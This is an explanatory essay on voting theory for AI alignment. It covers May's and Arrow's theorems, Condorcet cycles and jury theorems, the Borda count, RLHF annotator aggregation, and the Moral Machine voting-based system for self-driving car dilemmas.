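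In the recipe case, users could each choose whether to see the numbers, but a moderation policy or a car's response to brake failure has to be the same for everyone it affects. A defender of majority rule may accept lower total welfare because she thinks equal votes matter more. That is a respectable view about equality, but the difficulty of comparing preferences does not establish it, and with the recipes the comparison isn't difficult.

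### Three options and the Condorcet cycle

May's theorem covers only two options. Suppose 99 users now vote on all three answers to the painkiller question and split into equal groups:

| Voters | Best | Middle | Worst |
|---|---|---|---|
| 33 | A (full answer) | B (caution and referral) | C (refusal) |
| 33 | B | C | A |
| 33 | C | A | B |

This is the majority cycle described earlier, which Condorcet discovered in the 1780s. A beats B, B beats C and C beats A, each time by 66 to 33, so whatever the chatbot does, two thirds of its users would prefer a specific alternative.

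If the developer holds votes on two answers at a time, she can get any winner she likes by choosing their order. If A meets B first, A wins and then loses to C. If B meets C first, B wins and then loses to A. If C meets A first, C wins and then loses to B.

On these ballots, any rule that produces a ranking and meets both anonymity and neutrality must declare a three-way tie, so a better voting rule doesn't help. Maskin explains why. Suppose a rule ranks A above B. If we replace A with B, B with C and C with A on every ballot, neutrality requires the rule to rank B above C. But there are still 33 ballots of each kind, only cast by different voters, so by anonymity the result must be the same as before. The rule must therefore have ranked B above C on the original ballots too. Repeating the replacement shows that it also ranked C above A, and no ranking can have A above B, B above C and C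 above A. Starting with B above A fails in the same way.

A chatbot cannot answer with a tie, so either it picks randomly among the tied options or its developer gives some voter or option an advantage, which the conditions were meant to prevent.

Such an exact split is unlikely, and cycles in general may be rare. If all possible sets of rankings were equally likely, large electorates would often produce cycles, and more often with more options. But the Stanford Encyclopedia also reports that even small systematic departures from that assumption can make cycles much less likely.

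With more than two options, cycles can arise, and equal treatment may also fail to single out one voting rule. May thought the case of many options reduces to the case of two, because the group's choice can be built from its choices between each pair. Arrow replied, in a passage Hansen quotes, that this works only if the pairwise choices form a consistent order. Otherwise, many methods meet May's conditions, including plurality and rank-order voting (the Borda count).

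Later theorists have restored uniqueness by adding conditions, but different conditions lead to different rules. Horan, Osborne and Sanver (2019), in *Positively responsive collective choice rules and majority rule*, add a form of independence and get a rule that selects the Condorcet winner when there is one. Robert Goodin and Christian List proved similar theorems for plurality when ballots record only a first choice, and for approval voting when ballots list everything a voter finds acceptable. Since a designer can find a May-style theorem to support any of these rules, having one is not a reason to choose one rule over the others.

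### Arrow's theorem

Arrow asked whether any rule for combining rankings could meet five conditions:

- It works for every possible set of rankings (universal domain).
- It produces a collective ranking of all the options, without cycles (ordering).
- If everybody prefers one option to another, so does the collective ranking (the weak Pareto principle).
- The collective ranking of two options depends only on how each voter ranks those two (independence of irrelevant alternatives).
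- No voter's preferences always prevail regardless of what everybody else wants (non-dictatorship).

Kenneth Arrow proved in 1951 that with three or more options, no rule meets all five of his conditions. Weakening the conditions does not help much. Conitzer and colleagues note that a similar theorem holds for rules that only have to pick a winner. Allan Gibbard considered rules that must rank A above C whenever they rank A above B and B above C, but whose ties need not be consistent in this way. He showed in 1969 that if such a rule meets Arrow's other conditions, it gives power to an oligarchy in which every member has a veto.

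Majority voting on each pair of options fails only the ordering condition. Plurality, the Borda count and instant runoff all fail independence. But a rule fails a condition if it violates it on even one possible set of ballots, so it may still satisfy the condition on every set that ever occurs. Arrow's theorem doesn't apply to votes between two options, and it doesn't show that all voting rules are equally bad or that a dictator is inevitable. The political scientist William Riker took it as proof that no vote can reveal a "will of the people". Amartya Sen took it as proof that rankings contain too little information, which leaves room for better ballots. Sen's reading seems more useful for designers, who have much more freedom than election officials to decide what they ask people.

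In *AI Alignment and Social Choice*, Mishra (2023) applies the theorem to RLHF, with annotators as the voters and a model's possible conversations as the options. Mishra concludes that there is no unique voting rule for aligning a model while treating all annotators equally, so two companies whose annotators have the same preferences could still build models that behave differently. Developers should therefore publish the voting rule they use, preferably in each model's documentation.

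This is good advice, but it doesn't depend on Arrow's theorem, which does not stop developers from agreeing on one of the many rules that treat voters equally. Mishra's example shows only that different rules can pick different winners from the same ballots. In it, 30 per cent of annotators rank three conversations in the order 1, 2, 3, 45 per cent in the order 2, 3, 1, and 25 per cent in the order 3, 1, 2. Plurality picks conversation 2 and instant runoff picks conversation 1 (Mishra's text swaps the winners). The ballots also form a Condorcet cycle, which the paper does not mention.

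Mishra draws a more drastic conclusion, that any AI trained by RLHF will be misaligned with every user in some respect. The argument relies on Sen's proof that no rule can always respect two people's private choices and also follow every unanimous preference. In Sen's example, Prude would most like nobody to read *Lady Chatterley's Lover*, but would rather read it himself than let Lewd read it. Lewd would most like Prude to read it, but would rather read it himself than have nobody read it. If each man decides about his own reading, Lewd reads the book and Prude doesn't, even though both would prefer that Prude read it instead.

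That goes too far, because Sen's theorem shows that a conflict is possible, not that it always happens. The conflict arises only when people have preferences about what others read, which Stanford's textbook chapter calls nosy preferences. But according to the chapter, such preferences are everywhere in content moderation. Not wanting strangers to see instructions for making a bomb is one example. Sen's problem therefore applies to rules about what a chatbot may tell other people, and letting users adjust their own settings won't remove it.

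### Ways round the theorem

One way around Arrow's theorem is to give up universal domain. When voters' preferences fall along a single line, as on the original painkiller ballots, majority voting meets Arrow's other conditions. Sen found that a weaker restriction is enough, namely that for any three options, all voters agree that a particular one is not the worst, not the best, or not in the middle. Nobody ranked the careful answer last in the original poll, so a developer could have ruled out a cycle by checking that column alone. Dasgupta and Maskin, in *On the Robustness of Majority Rule*, show that majority rule meets a set of standard conditions on a wider range of such restricted preferences than essentially any other rule.

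Discussion may lead people to see a question along one dimension. Experiments in which people ranked options before and after deliberating together are consistent with this. But annotators who rate chatbot answers alone don't deliberate, and the developer can't require their opinions to fit along one dimension.

The more common response is to weaken independence. Conitzer and colleagues describe this as the general lesson of the literature since Arrow. Maskin goes further and argues that independence was a bad condition to begin with, because it prevents a voting rule from using the only evidence in a ranking about how strongly a voter prefers one option to another.

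If 55 people rank the options A, B, C and 45 rank them B, C, A, then B wins the Borda count by 145 to 110. If those 45 move C to the bottom and rank B, A, C, then A wins by 155 to 145, although nobody has changed their mind about A and B. This violates independence, but Maskin thinks it is reasonable. Suppose a voter values the three options at 9, 6 and 2, and an observer doesn't know which option has which value. If she ranks C between B and A, the gap between B and A is 7. Otherwise it is only 3 or 4. A voter who puts C in between is therefore likely to care more about getting B instead of A.

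Under Maskin's modified condition, the collective ranking of two options can depend only on which one each voter prefers and how many other options she ranks between them. Plurality and instant runoff fail this condition because an option can draw first-place votes away from a similar one and cause a third to win. The Borda count is the only rule that satisfies the condition along with anonymity, neutrality, positive responsiveness and a few technical conditions.

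The result has held up fairly well. Maskin's proof treats the voters as a continuum, like points on a line, but Barokas and Nitzan (2025) extend it to a finite number of voters in *Borda rule and arrow's independence condition in finite societies*. *Good election rules with more than three candidates are Borda* (2024) also proves a finite version for four or more options. But *Non-Borda elections under relaxed IIA conditions* (Gendler, 2024) finds rules quite unlike Borda's that meet the modified condition and other sensible requirements when there are exactly three options, as in the painkiller poll.

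So the Borda count has a claim to be the new default, but its supporters can no longer say that it avoids comparing people's preferences. As Maskin acknowledges, one voter who ranks B two places above A exactly cancels two voters who rank A one place above B. Another problem is that Maskin's observer cannot tell the options apart in advance, while a developer who writes them can. Suppose C is a clumsier wording of B. Everyone will rank B above C, and the 45 people who like B best will put C second. That gives the ballots on which B wins by 145 to 110. Without C, A would have beaten B by 55 to 45. C comes between B and A on those 45 ballots only because somebody added a bad paraphrase to the list, so its position is no evidence of strong feelings.

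The remaining way around Arrow's problem is to ask voters how much they care. But Sen proved that the problem remains if one person's scores can't be compared with another's. Grades such as "good" or "unacceptable" have the same weakness, because some people grade more harshly than others. Voters also have a reason to exaggerate.

If the designer does find a common scale, she can meet all Arrow's conditions, but she still has to choose a rule. She can add up everyone's welfare, as utilitarians do, or look first to the person who is worst off, as John Rawls proposed. Robert Deschamps and Louis Gevers proved in 1978 that, given fully comparable welfare and a few further conditions, these are essentially the only two possibilities. *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment* (2026) shows that in a simplified model of alignment, maximising total welfare is a standard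 optimisation problem, and that designers can easily build in other social objectives too. They still have to choose the objective themselves, so a designer who turned to voting because moral philosophers disagree would have to take a side in one of their long-standing disagreements.

### How much of the default is left

May's argument for majority rule still works for a choice between two options when neither deserves a head start and nobody has much more at stake than anybody else. With three or more options, equal treatment rules out giving the company's staff double votes or counting refusals twice, but it doesn't settle which voting rule to use. Plurality, the Copeland rule, the Borda count and instant runoff all treat voters and options equally, yet on the original painkiller ballots each of the three answers won under at least one of them. The designer needs some other reason to choose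 among these rules.

In *Designing Rules to Pick a Rule*, Berker, Armstrong and colleagues (2025) propose using the ballots to choose the voting rule. They consider only rules that satisfy anonymity and neutrality, randomly split the voters into two groups, and apply each rule to both. They then choose the rule whose two collective rankings differ least, on average over many splits. This would stop a developer from picking a rule after seeing who wins under it, provided she had fixed the list of rules beforehand. It also makes results depend less on which annotators took part. But a consistent rule can still overrule the same few voters every time.

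In *Classes of Aggregation Rules for Ethical Decision Making in Automated Systems*, Fioravanti, Rahwan and Tohmé hoped to make the choice unnecessary by finding rules that never select an option if a majority prefers another one to it. No rule can do this if voters may rank the options in any way, because majority preferences can form a cycle in which every option loses to another. Seven well-known rules fail even a weaker version of the requirement.

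The three researchers then assume that the rankings come from a particular kind of statistical model. Each option has a typical value for the population, and each voter's ranking reflects those values plus random variation, independent for each option. In this model, majority preferences follow the order of the typical values, from highest to lowest, so they cannot form cycles. Many familiar rules, including the Borda count, select the same option, and removing a losing option never changes the winner. A designer could then justify a decision by citing the merits of all these rules.

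That would be a real default, but the rules agree because of the model. The paper includes a set of rankings, equivalent to 11 ballots, that contains no cycle, yet the rules disagree on it. One option beats both others head to head, while another wins the Borda count by 14 points to 12. A model of this kind, fitted to the 99 users in the Condorcet cycle, would give A, B and C the same typical value, which is a tie, even though each option loses to another by two to one. It treats the users' disagreement as random variation around a shared opinion. That may fairly describe people who click carelessly or misread a question, but the 99 users form three groups who want different things.

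## Cancelling out individual error as a reason to vote

It makes sense to treat disagreement as random variation if a question has a right answer and people disagree because some of them have made mistakes. If the painkiller question is like that, a vote could find the right answer as well as treat the users equally.

Conitzer and colleagues (2017) argued that combining many people's moral views might produce a better system than any one person, with idiosyncratic moral mistakes "washed out in the aggregate". They were responding to the worry that a machine that learns morality from people can never be morally better than they are. Sinnott-Armstrong and Skorburg (2021), in *How AI Can Aid Bioethics*, list ignorance, confusion and bias as sources of moral error. One user may be too cautious because she has just read about an overdose, and another too relaxed because he misread the packet.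 When both vote, their errors shift the result in opposite directions.

### Condorcet's jury theorem

Condorcet worked out in 1785 when errors cancel in this way. Suppose there are two options, one of them correct, and an odd number of voters, n, so that they cannot tie. Each voter picks the correct option with the same probability p, which is above one half. The voters are also independent, meaning that whether one of them is right has no bearing on whether another is. The probability that the majority is right is then the sum of

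C(n, k) × pᵏ × (1 − p)ⁿ⁻ᵏ

for every k from (n + 1)/2 to n. Here k is the number of voters who are right, and C(n, k) is the number of ways to pick k voters out of n. With three voters and p = 0.6, all three are right with probability 0.6³ = 0.216, and exactly two are right with probability 3 × 0.6² × 0.4 = 0.432. The majority is therefore right 64.8 per cent of the time, slightly more often than each voter alone. Condorcet's theorem is that this probability keeps rising as voters join, and approaches 1.

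| Chance that each voter is right | 3 voters | 11 voters | 101 voters | 1,001 voters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 64.8% | 75.3% | 97.9% | over 99.9% |
| 51% | 51.5% | 52.7% | 58.0% | 73.7% |
| 45% | 42.5% | 36.7% | 15.6% | under 0.1% |

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jury Theorems* (2021) compares voters to tosses of a coin biased towards the truth. The more tosses there are, the more likely it is that most of them come up right. But if each voter is right less than half the time, adding voters makes the majority less likely to be right. With 101 voters who are each right 45 per cent of the time, the majority is right only about 16 per cent of the time.

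According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on social choice, no rule is more reliable than majority rule when p is above one half and the two options are equally likely to be correct before anyone votes. This seems to give a designer with two options a second argument for majority rule, separate from May's.

### Voting rules as estimates

Condorcet applied the same idea to rankings. Suppose the options have a true order from best to worst, and each voter judges each pair correctly with probability p. The natural estimate is the order that would make the actual ballots most likely, which statisticians call the maximum likelihood estimate. Condorcet solved the problem for two and three options. Conitzer and Sandholm (2012), in *Common Voting Rules as Maximum Likelihood Estimators*, credit H. P. Young with solving the general case two centuries later. The solution is to choose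 the order that contradicts the fewest of the voters' pairwise judgements. John Kemeny had already proposed this rule, which is named after him.

The Kemeny rule makes a majority cycle look much less alarming. Suppose that out of 100 voters, 55 prefer A to B, 75 prefer B to C and 70 prefer C to A. A true order cannot contain a cycle, so at least one of these majorities must be wrong, and the narrowest is the most likely to be. The Kemeny rule therefore sets aside the majority for A over B and returns the order B, C, A.

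Finding the best single option is a slightly different problem. Condorcet thought the option most likely to be best was one that beats every other head to head. Young (1988), in *Condorcet's Theory of Voting*, showed that this is not always true and that Borda's rule sometimes gives a better estimate. According to *A Maximum Likelihood Approach For Selecting Sets of Alternatives* (2012), the Borda winner is the best estimate when voters make enough mistakes. So if one option really is best, the choice between Borda's and Condorcet's approaches depends partly on how often voters are wrong.

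Conitzer and Sandholm reversed Young's question by asking what pattern of errors, if any, would make each familiar voting rule the best estimate of the correct option. For rules that award points by position, they found a simple pattern in which each extra point doubles the probability that a voter puts the correct option in that position. With three options, the Borda count fits voters who rank the correct option first, second and last in the proportions 4 to 2 to 1. Plurality fits the proportions 2 to 1 to 1. Under plurality's pattern, a voter who doesn't rank the correct option first is as likely to put it last as second, so ranking an option second rather than last gives no information about whether it is correct.

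Choosing a rule then means taking a view about how voters make mistakes, and that view can change which answer wins. In the original painkiller poll, B had 120 Borda points to A's 90. Under the Borda pattern, those ballots are 2³⁰, or about a billion, times as likely if B is the best answer as if A is. Under the plurality pattern, they are 2²⁵, or about 33 million, times as likely if A is the best answer as if B is. Both ratios are implausibly large, and neither pattern fits the ballots. If B were best and voters erred in the Borda way, about 57 of the 100 should have ranked it first and 14 last, but 20 ranked it first and nobody ranked it last. If A were best and voters erred in the plurality way, about 25 should have ranked it second, but nobody did.

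Some rules are not the best estimate under any pattern of independent errors. Adapting an example from Conitzer and Sandholm, suppose that in one group of 13 users, 6 rank the answers A, B, C, 4 rank them B, A, C and 3 rank them C, B, A. Instant runoff removes C, and B then beats A by 7 to 6. A second group of 13 votes the same way with A and C swapped, so B wins there too. If the groups vote together, however, B has 8 first places against 9 each for A and C, and goes out first. As a way of weighing evidence this is hopeless, because two independent groups that point to the same answer should not point away from it when combined. (Instant runoff can still be the best estimate of a complete ranking, under a rather odd pattern of errors.)

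Conitzer and Sandholm also prove that if errors need not be independent, every voting rule gives the best estimate under some pattern of errors. A designer who defends her rule as an estimate therefore has to describe the errors she expects and explain why she expects them. *Robust Voting Rules from Algorithmic Robust Statistics* (2021) warns that a small group of colluding voters can shift such an estimate drastically.

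### Is there a right answer to find?

At a cattle fair in 1906, the scientist Francis Galton collected guesses of the slaughtered weight of an ox. The middle guess was within 0.8 per cent of the actual weight. Nobody can check a vote on a moral question against a measurement, as Galton could with the guesses. Some philosophers also deny that moral questions have correct answers, in which case voters would have nothing to estimate.

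This objection overstates what jury theorems require. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, they require only that the correct answer not depend on who votes or how the votes are counted. The standard for correctness could be one that a society constructed for itself, as long as it existed before the vote, so someone who thinks morality is a human invention can still use the theorems.

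The vaguer the question, the weaker the evidence votes provide for any one answer. "Which reply is best?" might mean the reply a user would like to receive, or the one a chatbot ought to give a stranger. If each voter correctly judges which of two replies suits them better, a majority vote will pick the one that suits more people, which may not be the morally right one.

### Errors that voters share

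Secret ballots stop voters from copying each other, but they don't make the voters' errors independent. People who read the same news and went to similar schools tend to be wrong about the same things. Conitzer and colleagues acknowledge that two descriptions of one dilemma can produce consistently different answers. If everyone sees the same slanted wording, adding more voters won't cancel out the slant. A developer can fix that by giving different voters different wordings. A bias that comes from who the voters are, such as one that most humans share about farm animals, is much harder to fix.

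Franz Dietrich and Kai Spiekermann proved a jury theorem that allows for such shared influences. Suppose that on three quarters of questions the common evidence is helpful and each voter is right 70 per cent of the time, while on the remaining quarter it is misleading and each voter is right only 30 per cent of the time. Overall, each voter is right 60 per cent of the time, as in the first row of the table. But a majority of 101 voters is right only about 75 per cent of the time, instead of 98, because it gets nearly all the misleading questions wrong, and a million voters would do no better. Under their assumptions a larger group is still more reliable than a smaller one, but it cannot be more reliable than the evidence its members share.

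This seems to be the right version of the theorem for moral questions. It also explains why Condorcet's two assumptions are hard to defend together. Voters look independent only if we hold fixed everything that influences them all, such as an alarming news story about overdoses, but given that story, they may well be wrong more often than right.

Another possible response is to model how voters influence each other. *Objective Social Choice* (2020) describes one such model, in which pairs of voters learn about the truth together. Even with two options, computing the best estimate is intractable in general, and a developer would also need to know who had talked to whom.

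Discussion before a vote exposes people to more of the same influences, but it also gives each of them more information. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia, the resulting gain in competence should usually outweigh the effect of shared influences, except when people follow a bad opinion leader or imitate one another in a cascade.

### Are voters right more often than not?

*Moral disagreement and artificial intelligence* (Robinson, 2023) asks whether finding the correct moral theory is like finding the correct theory of physics. If it is, counting votes might produce a "folk morality" as unreliable as folk physics. The Bangalore participants who preferred antibiotics for a cold show how popular opinion can be wrong even about a medical fact. When most people share a misconception, adding voters makes the wrong answer more likely to win.

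Defenders of voting can reply that moral philosophers rely on people's judgements too. In reflective equilibrium, a method John Rawls made famous, philosophers adjust principles and judgements about cases until the two fit. A theory that required surgeons to kill one healthy patient to save five others would lose support because nearly everyone finds that monstrous. If ordinary judgements were no more reliable than chance, ethicists would have little to test their theories against.

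That is a good reply to anyone who thinks moral judgements are worthless as evidence. It does less to support a count of votes. Rawls had in mind considered judgements, which people make calmly and with the relevant facts, and many clicks on a website don't qualify. Reflective equilibrium also allows a philosopher to reject a popular judgement that conflicts with everything else she has reason to believe. (Rawls himself doubted that votes could be independent enough for Condorcet's theorem.)

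With more than two options, a group can find the correct one even if each voter is right less than half the time. Christian List and Robert Goodin showed that plurality voting also becomes almost certain to pick the correct option in a large group, provided voters are independent and each is more likely to choose it than any particular wrong one. With three options, it is enough for each voter to have a 40 per cent chance of choosing the correct one and a 30 per cent chance of choosing each of the others.

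But the result of a vote doesn't show how competent the voters are. We would expect a vote of 60 to 40 whether each voter is right 60 per cent of the time or wrong 60 per cent of the time. Moral questions have no independent check like weighing the ox. A designer therefore needs some other reason to trust the voters, and that will usually involve moral judgements of her own.

### Noise or conflict

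Robinson distinguishes two ordinary kinds of disagreement. In the first, Alice thinks the cinema is open and Bob thinks it is closed. Each opinion is evidence about the cinema, and anyone who knows it is closed can disregard Alice's without treating her unfairly. In the second, Carla and Dan are planning a holiday together, but she wants to ski and he wants to snorkel. Neither is mistaken, so they need a fair compromise.

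The hope that voting will cancel out errors assumes that voters are like Alice and Bob, who disagree because each makes random errors about the same truth. The argument from equal treatment fits Carla and Dan, who have a conflict to settle. Moral disagreement could call for either reducing error or settling a conflict fairly. Robinson argues that even if moral facts exist, a fair compromise may still be the right way to handle a dispute about them.

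What a designer owes the losing side depends on whether the vote corrects errors or settles a conflict. Suppose 60 users vote for the full answer and 40 for refusal. If the users judge independently, each is right 60 per cent of the time, and both answers were equally plausible beforehand, the odds that the majority is right are 1.5²⁰ to 1, or more than 3,000 to 1. The 40 are then almost certainly mistaken, and the designer may owe them only an explanation. If the vote settles a conflict instead, the 40 have made no mistake, and the designer has a reason to look for something they could accept, such as the careful answer.

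A designer may want to rely on both arguments, since both favour majority rule when there are two options and equally competent voters. But if some voters are more competent than others, the most accurate rule gives them more weight. For independent voters, the best weight is the logarithm of p/(1 − p), where p is the voter's probability of being right. A pharmacist who is right 90 per cent of the time should then outweigh five users who disagree with her and are each right 60 per cent of the time, but not six. Anyone who is usually wrong should get a negative weight. Equal treatment rules out such weighting. The philosopher David Estlund defends equal votes by arguing that nobody can establish who is more competent beyond reasonable doubt, so those with less say could rightly object. That is a sound reason for caution about moral expertise, but a weaker one for factual questions, such as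 what dose of a drug damages the liver.

A designer who uses voting for its accuracy also has a reason not to obey the result automatically. Robinson discusses systems that treat people's disagreement as a reason to be uncertain about what is right, and then weigh how bad each possible mistake would be. Such a system might choose the careful answer even if the votes made the full answer 60 per cent likely to be right. A designer who overrides a majority for this reason is using its votes as evidence, so she can't also claim that the users made the decision.

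The two arguments work together best when they apply to different questions. Bachmann and colleagues generally treat social choice as a way to reach a compromise, but they list epistemic voting, which aims at the truth, as a tool for particular steps in building an AI system. In the painkiller case, how often overdose figures lead to harm is a factual question, and how much risk an adult may choose to run is largely a moral one. A voter who ranks refusal first may overestimate the danger, or she may know the true figure and think it too high, and her ballot does not distinguish between these reasons. A developer could ask for each judgement separately, check the first against medical evidence, and give every user an equal vote on the second.

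## The Moral Machine system: voting by learned models of voters

A designer who wants voters to judge only the moral part of a question can specify the facts in advance. The Moral Machine, a website that opened in June 2016, did this for car crashes. Each visitor saw a self-driving car with failed brakes that could either stay on course and kill one group or swerve and kill another. The site presented the facts as certain, so visitors didn't have to guess whether the figure on the crossing was a child or how likely she was to die. They clicked on the outcome they preferred and moved on to the next dilemma.

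### What the visitors chose

*The Moral Machine experiment* (Awad, Dsouza and colleagues, 2018) describes how the site built its dilemmas. Each group in a dilemma had one to five characters, drawn from 20 types that included a baby in a pushchair, an executive, a homeless person, a criminal and a dog. A session had 13 dilemmas. One was completely random, and the other twelve tested six contrasts twice each: men and women, young and old, fit and overweight, high and low status, humans and pets, and more and fewer lives. The site also varied whether the victims were passengers or pedestrians, whether the pedestrians were crossing legally, and which group would die if the car did nothing. This gave about 26 million possible dilemmas.

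More than 2.3 million people in 233 countries and territories made nearly 40 million of these choices. They most strongly preferred to spare humans over animals, more lives over fewer, and the young over the old. When one group was young and the other old, they spared the young about three times in four. They had weaker preferences for sparing people crossing legally, people of high status, the fit, women, and pedestrians over passengers, and a slight preference for letting the car stay on course. Awad and colleagues found that respondents' sex, age, education, income, politics or religion did not reverse any of these preferences. Men, for example, also preferred to spare women, though less strongly than women did.

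Countries differed more. People in a broadly eastern group, which included Japan, Indonesia and Saudi Arabia, cared much less about sparing the young. People in a southern group, made up of Latin America and some countries with French influence, cared more about it and had a weaker preference for humans over pets. People in countries with more economic inequality also distinguished more sharply between high-status and low-status characters, and it isn't obvious that a car should copy this pattern.

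Visitors chose to take part, so they were not a representative sample of their countries. Awad and colleagues therefore warn policymakers against treating the data as conclusive evidence of what societies want. They also say that public preferences need not be the main guide to policy, though people may refuse to buy or tolerate cars whose rules they find repugnant. They wanted to start a public conversation, but Noothigattu's team went further and used answers from the same site to build a system that could decide for the car.

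### From clicks to a voter model

*A Voting-Based System for Ethical Decision Making* replaces a live vote with four steps:

1. Ask many people to choose between pairs of outcomes.
2. Use each person's answers to fit a voter model, which predicts how she would rank outcomes she has never seen.
3. Combine all the voter models into one summary model.
4. When a dilemma arises, use the summary model to predict how the voters would rank the available outcomes, and apply a voting rule to those rankings.

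For the first step the team had 18,254,285 comparisons from 1,303,778 people, about 14 per person. They described each outcome with 23 numbers, called features. Twenty of these count the victims of each character type. The other three record whether the victims are passengers or pedestrians, whether they are crossing legally, and how many there are in total.

In the second step, each voter gets a weight for every feature, which measures how much better or worse that feature makes an outcome in her view. The weights together are written as β. An outcome's average utility for her is the sum of its features, each multiplied by its weight. If a voter's weights are −0.5 for each adult killed and −0.8 for each child, then killing three adults has an average utility of −1.5, and killing one child has an average utility of −0.8.

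People don't always answer consistently, so the model adds a random amount to each utility before comparing them. This makes it a random utility model, a type that psychologists and economists have long used for choices. In the Thurstone–Mosteller version, which the team used, the random amounts are independent and follow a normal distribution (the bell curve) with variance ½. The difference between two of them then has variance 1, and the probability that the voter chooses outcome c over outcome r is

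Φ(β · (c − r))

where β · (c − r) is the difference in average utility and Φ(t) is the probability that a standard normal variable falls below t. The voter in the example prefers killing the child to killing three adults by 0.7, so the model predicts that choice with probability Φ(0.7), or 76 per cent.

Fitting the model means searching for the weights that make her actual answers most probable. If she chose cⱼ and rejected rⱼ in her j-th comparison, these are the weights that maximise the log-likelihood

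Σⱼ log Φ(β · (cⱼ − rⱼ))

If she spared the child, an answer with a probability of only 24 per cent under the weights above, her choice would shift those weights towards protecting children. The function has a single peak or plateau, so a search cannot get stuck on a lower peak. A computer can therefore fit models for a million people.

A voter's weights also reflect how predictable she is. The random part has the same size for everybody, so the more consistently someone follows a rule, the larger her weights. With 14 answers and 23 features, some set of weights will usually fit every answer a person gave. Scaling those weights up always makes her answers more probable, so something besides the likelihood, such as a penalty on large weights, has to determine their size.

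### One average voter

The third step replaces 1.3 million voter models with one. The team averaged the voters' weights for each feature and proved that a model with these average weights comes as close as possible, by a standard statistical measure, to the average of the voters' utilities. They can do this long before any crash, so the car then only has to calculate one utility for each available outcome and choose the outcome with the highest.

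Averaging the weights gives the same result as averaging the voters' utilities for each outcome. This makes the system closer to adding up welfare than to counting ballots, and it can overrule a majority. Suppose 60 of 100 voters favour outcome A over B by 1.5 units of utility, while 40 favour B by 3 units. Their models predict that about 56 of the 100 would vote for A. But A's average utility minus B's is 0.6 × 1.5 − 0.4 × 3 = −0.3, so the system chooses B.

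The size of a voter's weights measures how predictably she answers, which is a poor guide to how much she cares. A utilitarian who welcomed this result because the 40 seem to care more would therefore be relying on weak evidence. For example, a visitor who always spares the passengers to save time could outweigh someone who thinks hard about each case and sometimes changes her mind. Averaging the weights brings back the comparison between people that ranked ballots avoid, with no argument that the units mean the same for everyone.

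### Why the common rules agree

The fourth step calls for a voting rule. To prove that the common rules all accept the same winner under their summary model, the team use an idea they call swap-dominance. One option swap-dominates another if every ranking that places it higher is at least as common as the same ranking with the two options exchanged. Suppose a car can stay in its lane (S), swerve left (L) or swerve right (R), and 100 voters rank these as follows:

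| Ranking with S above L | Voters | Same ranking with S and L exchanged | Voters |
|---|---|---|---|
| S, L, R | 30 | L, S, R | 20 |
| S, R, L | 20 | L, R, S | 10 |
| R, S, L | 12 | R, L, S | 8 |

S swap-dominates L, because the number on the left is larger in every row. Suppose a rule that is anonymous, neutral and monotonic chose L but not S. Monotonic means that an option never loses by moving up on somebody's ballot, nor wins by moving down. If 10 voters in the first row, 10 in the second and 4 in the third exchange S and L on their ballots, L only moves up and S only moves down, so L must still win and S must still lose. But the numbers on the left and right have now changed places, which gives the original set of ballots with the names S and L exchanged. By neutrality, S must now win, which is a contradiction. So no such rule can choose L without S.

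S also swap-dominates R on these ballots, so S must win or tie for first place under every such rule, including plurality, the Borda count and the Copeland rule.

In the summary model, the option with the highest average utility always swap-dominates all the others. The model adds random noise from the same distribution to each option's average utility, so a ranking that puts the better of two options higher is at least as likely as the same ranking with those two swapped. The car can therefore choose the option with the highest average utility without anyone having to decide between Borda and Condorcet.

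Real ballots don't always have this structure. In the original painkiller poll, no answer swap-dominates any other, which is why the rules could choose different winners. Between A and B, for instance, 45 people ranked A, B, C and nobody ranked B, A, C, but 20 ranked B, C, A and nobody ranked A, C, B.

The rules agree only because the team first averaged all the voters into one simple model. Like the model Fioravanti's group assumed, it treats disagreement as random variation around a shared view. In the example of 60 voters against 40, this averaging decides the result before any voting rule is applied, so every reasonable rule chooses B, even though most of the ballots predicted for the actual voters go to A.

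Noothigattu's team suggest that a mixture of several models might summarise the voters more accurately. It could separate a bloc that puts passengers first from one that puts pedestrians first. They point out that their theory would then no longer apply, and they leave open how to combine the models. Keeping the blocs separate would therefore bring back the problem of choosing a voting rule.

### What the accuracy figures measure

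The team tested the learning step on invented voters, whose true weights they knew. They generated 20 voters, simulated their answers to pairs of options, and fitted a model to each. They then compared the Borda winner among five new options under the fitted weights with the winner under the true ones. With ten features and 30 comparisons per voter, the two matched 84.3 per cent of the time. They also tried more comparisons and more features:

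| | 30 comparisons per voter | 100 comparisons per voter |
|---|---|---|
| 10 features | 84.3% | 92.4% |
| 20 features | 74.6% | 88.2% |

The Moral Machine system has 23 features and about 14 comparisons per voter, a harder case than any in the table. But it also has far more voters, and errors in their individual models partly cancel out. With ten features and 30 comparisons per voter, doubling the number of invented voters from 20 to 40 raised accuracy to 89.3 per cent. Because these differences affect accuracy in opposite directions, the results on invented voters don't show how accurate the real system is. The invented voters also answered exactly as the model assumes, and real people may not.

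For the real data, the team could test only the summary. In 3,000 dilemmas, they compared the average voter's choice with the collective choice of the separate voter models. To find the collective choice, they repeatedly picked a voter at random and generated a ranking from her model, then applied the Borda count to all the rankings. The two methods gave the same outcome in 98.2 per cent of dilemmas with two options and 95.1 per cent of those with ten.

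So averaging, which can overrule a majority in principle, rarely disagreed with the Borda count on this data. This is useful for engineering because the average is much faster to use. But the figures do not measure agreement with real votes. Both methods use the same voter models, so they could agree even if those models misrepresented the voters. The team acknowledges that nobody knows what the 1.3 million people would have chosen in a new dilemma.

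The figures also do not measure moral correctness. A system trained on people who would always sacrifice the homeless could match its voter models just as closely.

### Objections to the voters and the features

Visitors may have known little about the dilemmas or clicked without thinking. The team reply that much of this noise cancels out when they combine the models, but combining them doesn't remove mistakes that most visitors share. The team also point to a food charity that later used the same approach with a few dozen people who knew its work well. This is a better answer, though it supports the method rather than the Moral Machine data.

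"A Voting-Based System for Ethical Decision Making" acknowledges that 14 answers may be too few for an accurate model of one person. It cites later work that assumes all voters' weights come from a common distribution, so that each person's model can also learn from everyone else's answers. This approach predicted visitors' choices better. But it makes a person who has given few answers look more like the average visitor than she is, which matters most for people with unusual views.

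The features are more contentious. The team ask whether a car should consider sex and profession when deciding who lives, and they don't defend doing so. They say that choosing features will be a major problem for any system that learns ethics from data. They also concede that their outcomes leave out probabilities and degrees of harm. Treating the facts of each dilemma as certain avoided factual disputes, but it also made the dilemmas unlike real crashes, in which a car might be 70 per cent sure that a shape is a person and unable to tell whether that person is a doctor.

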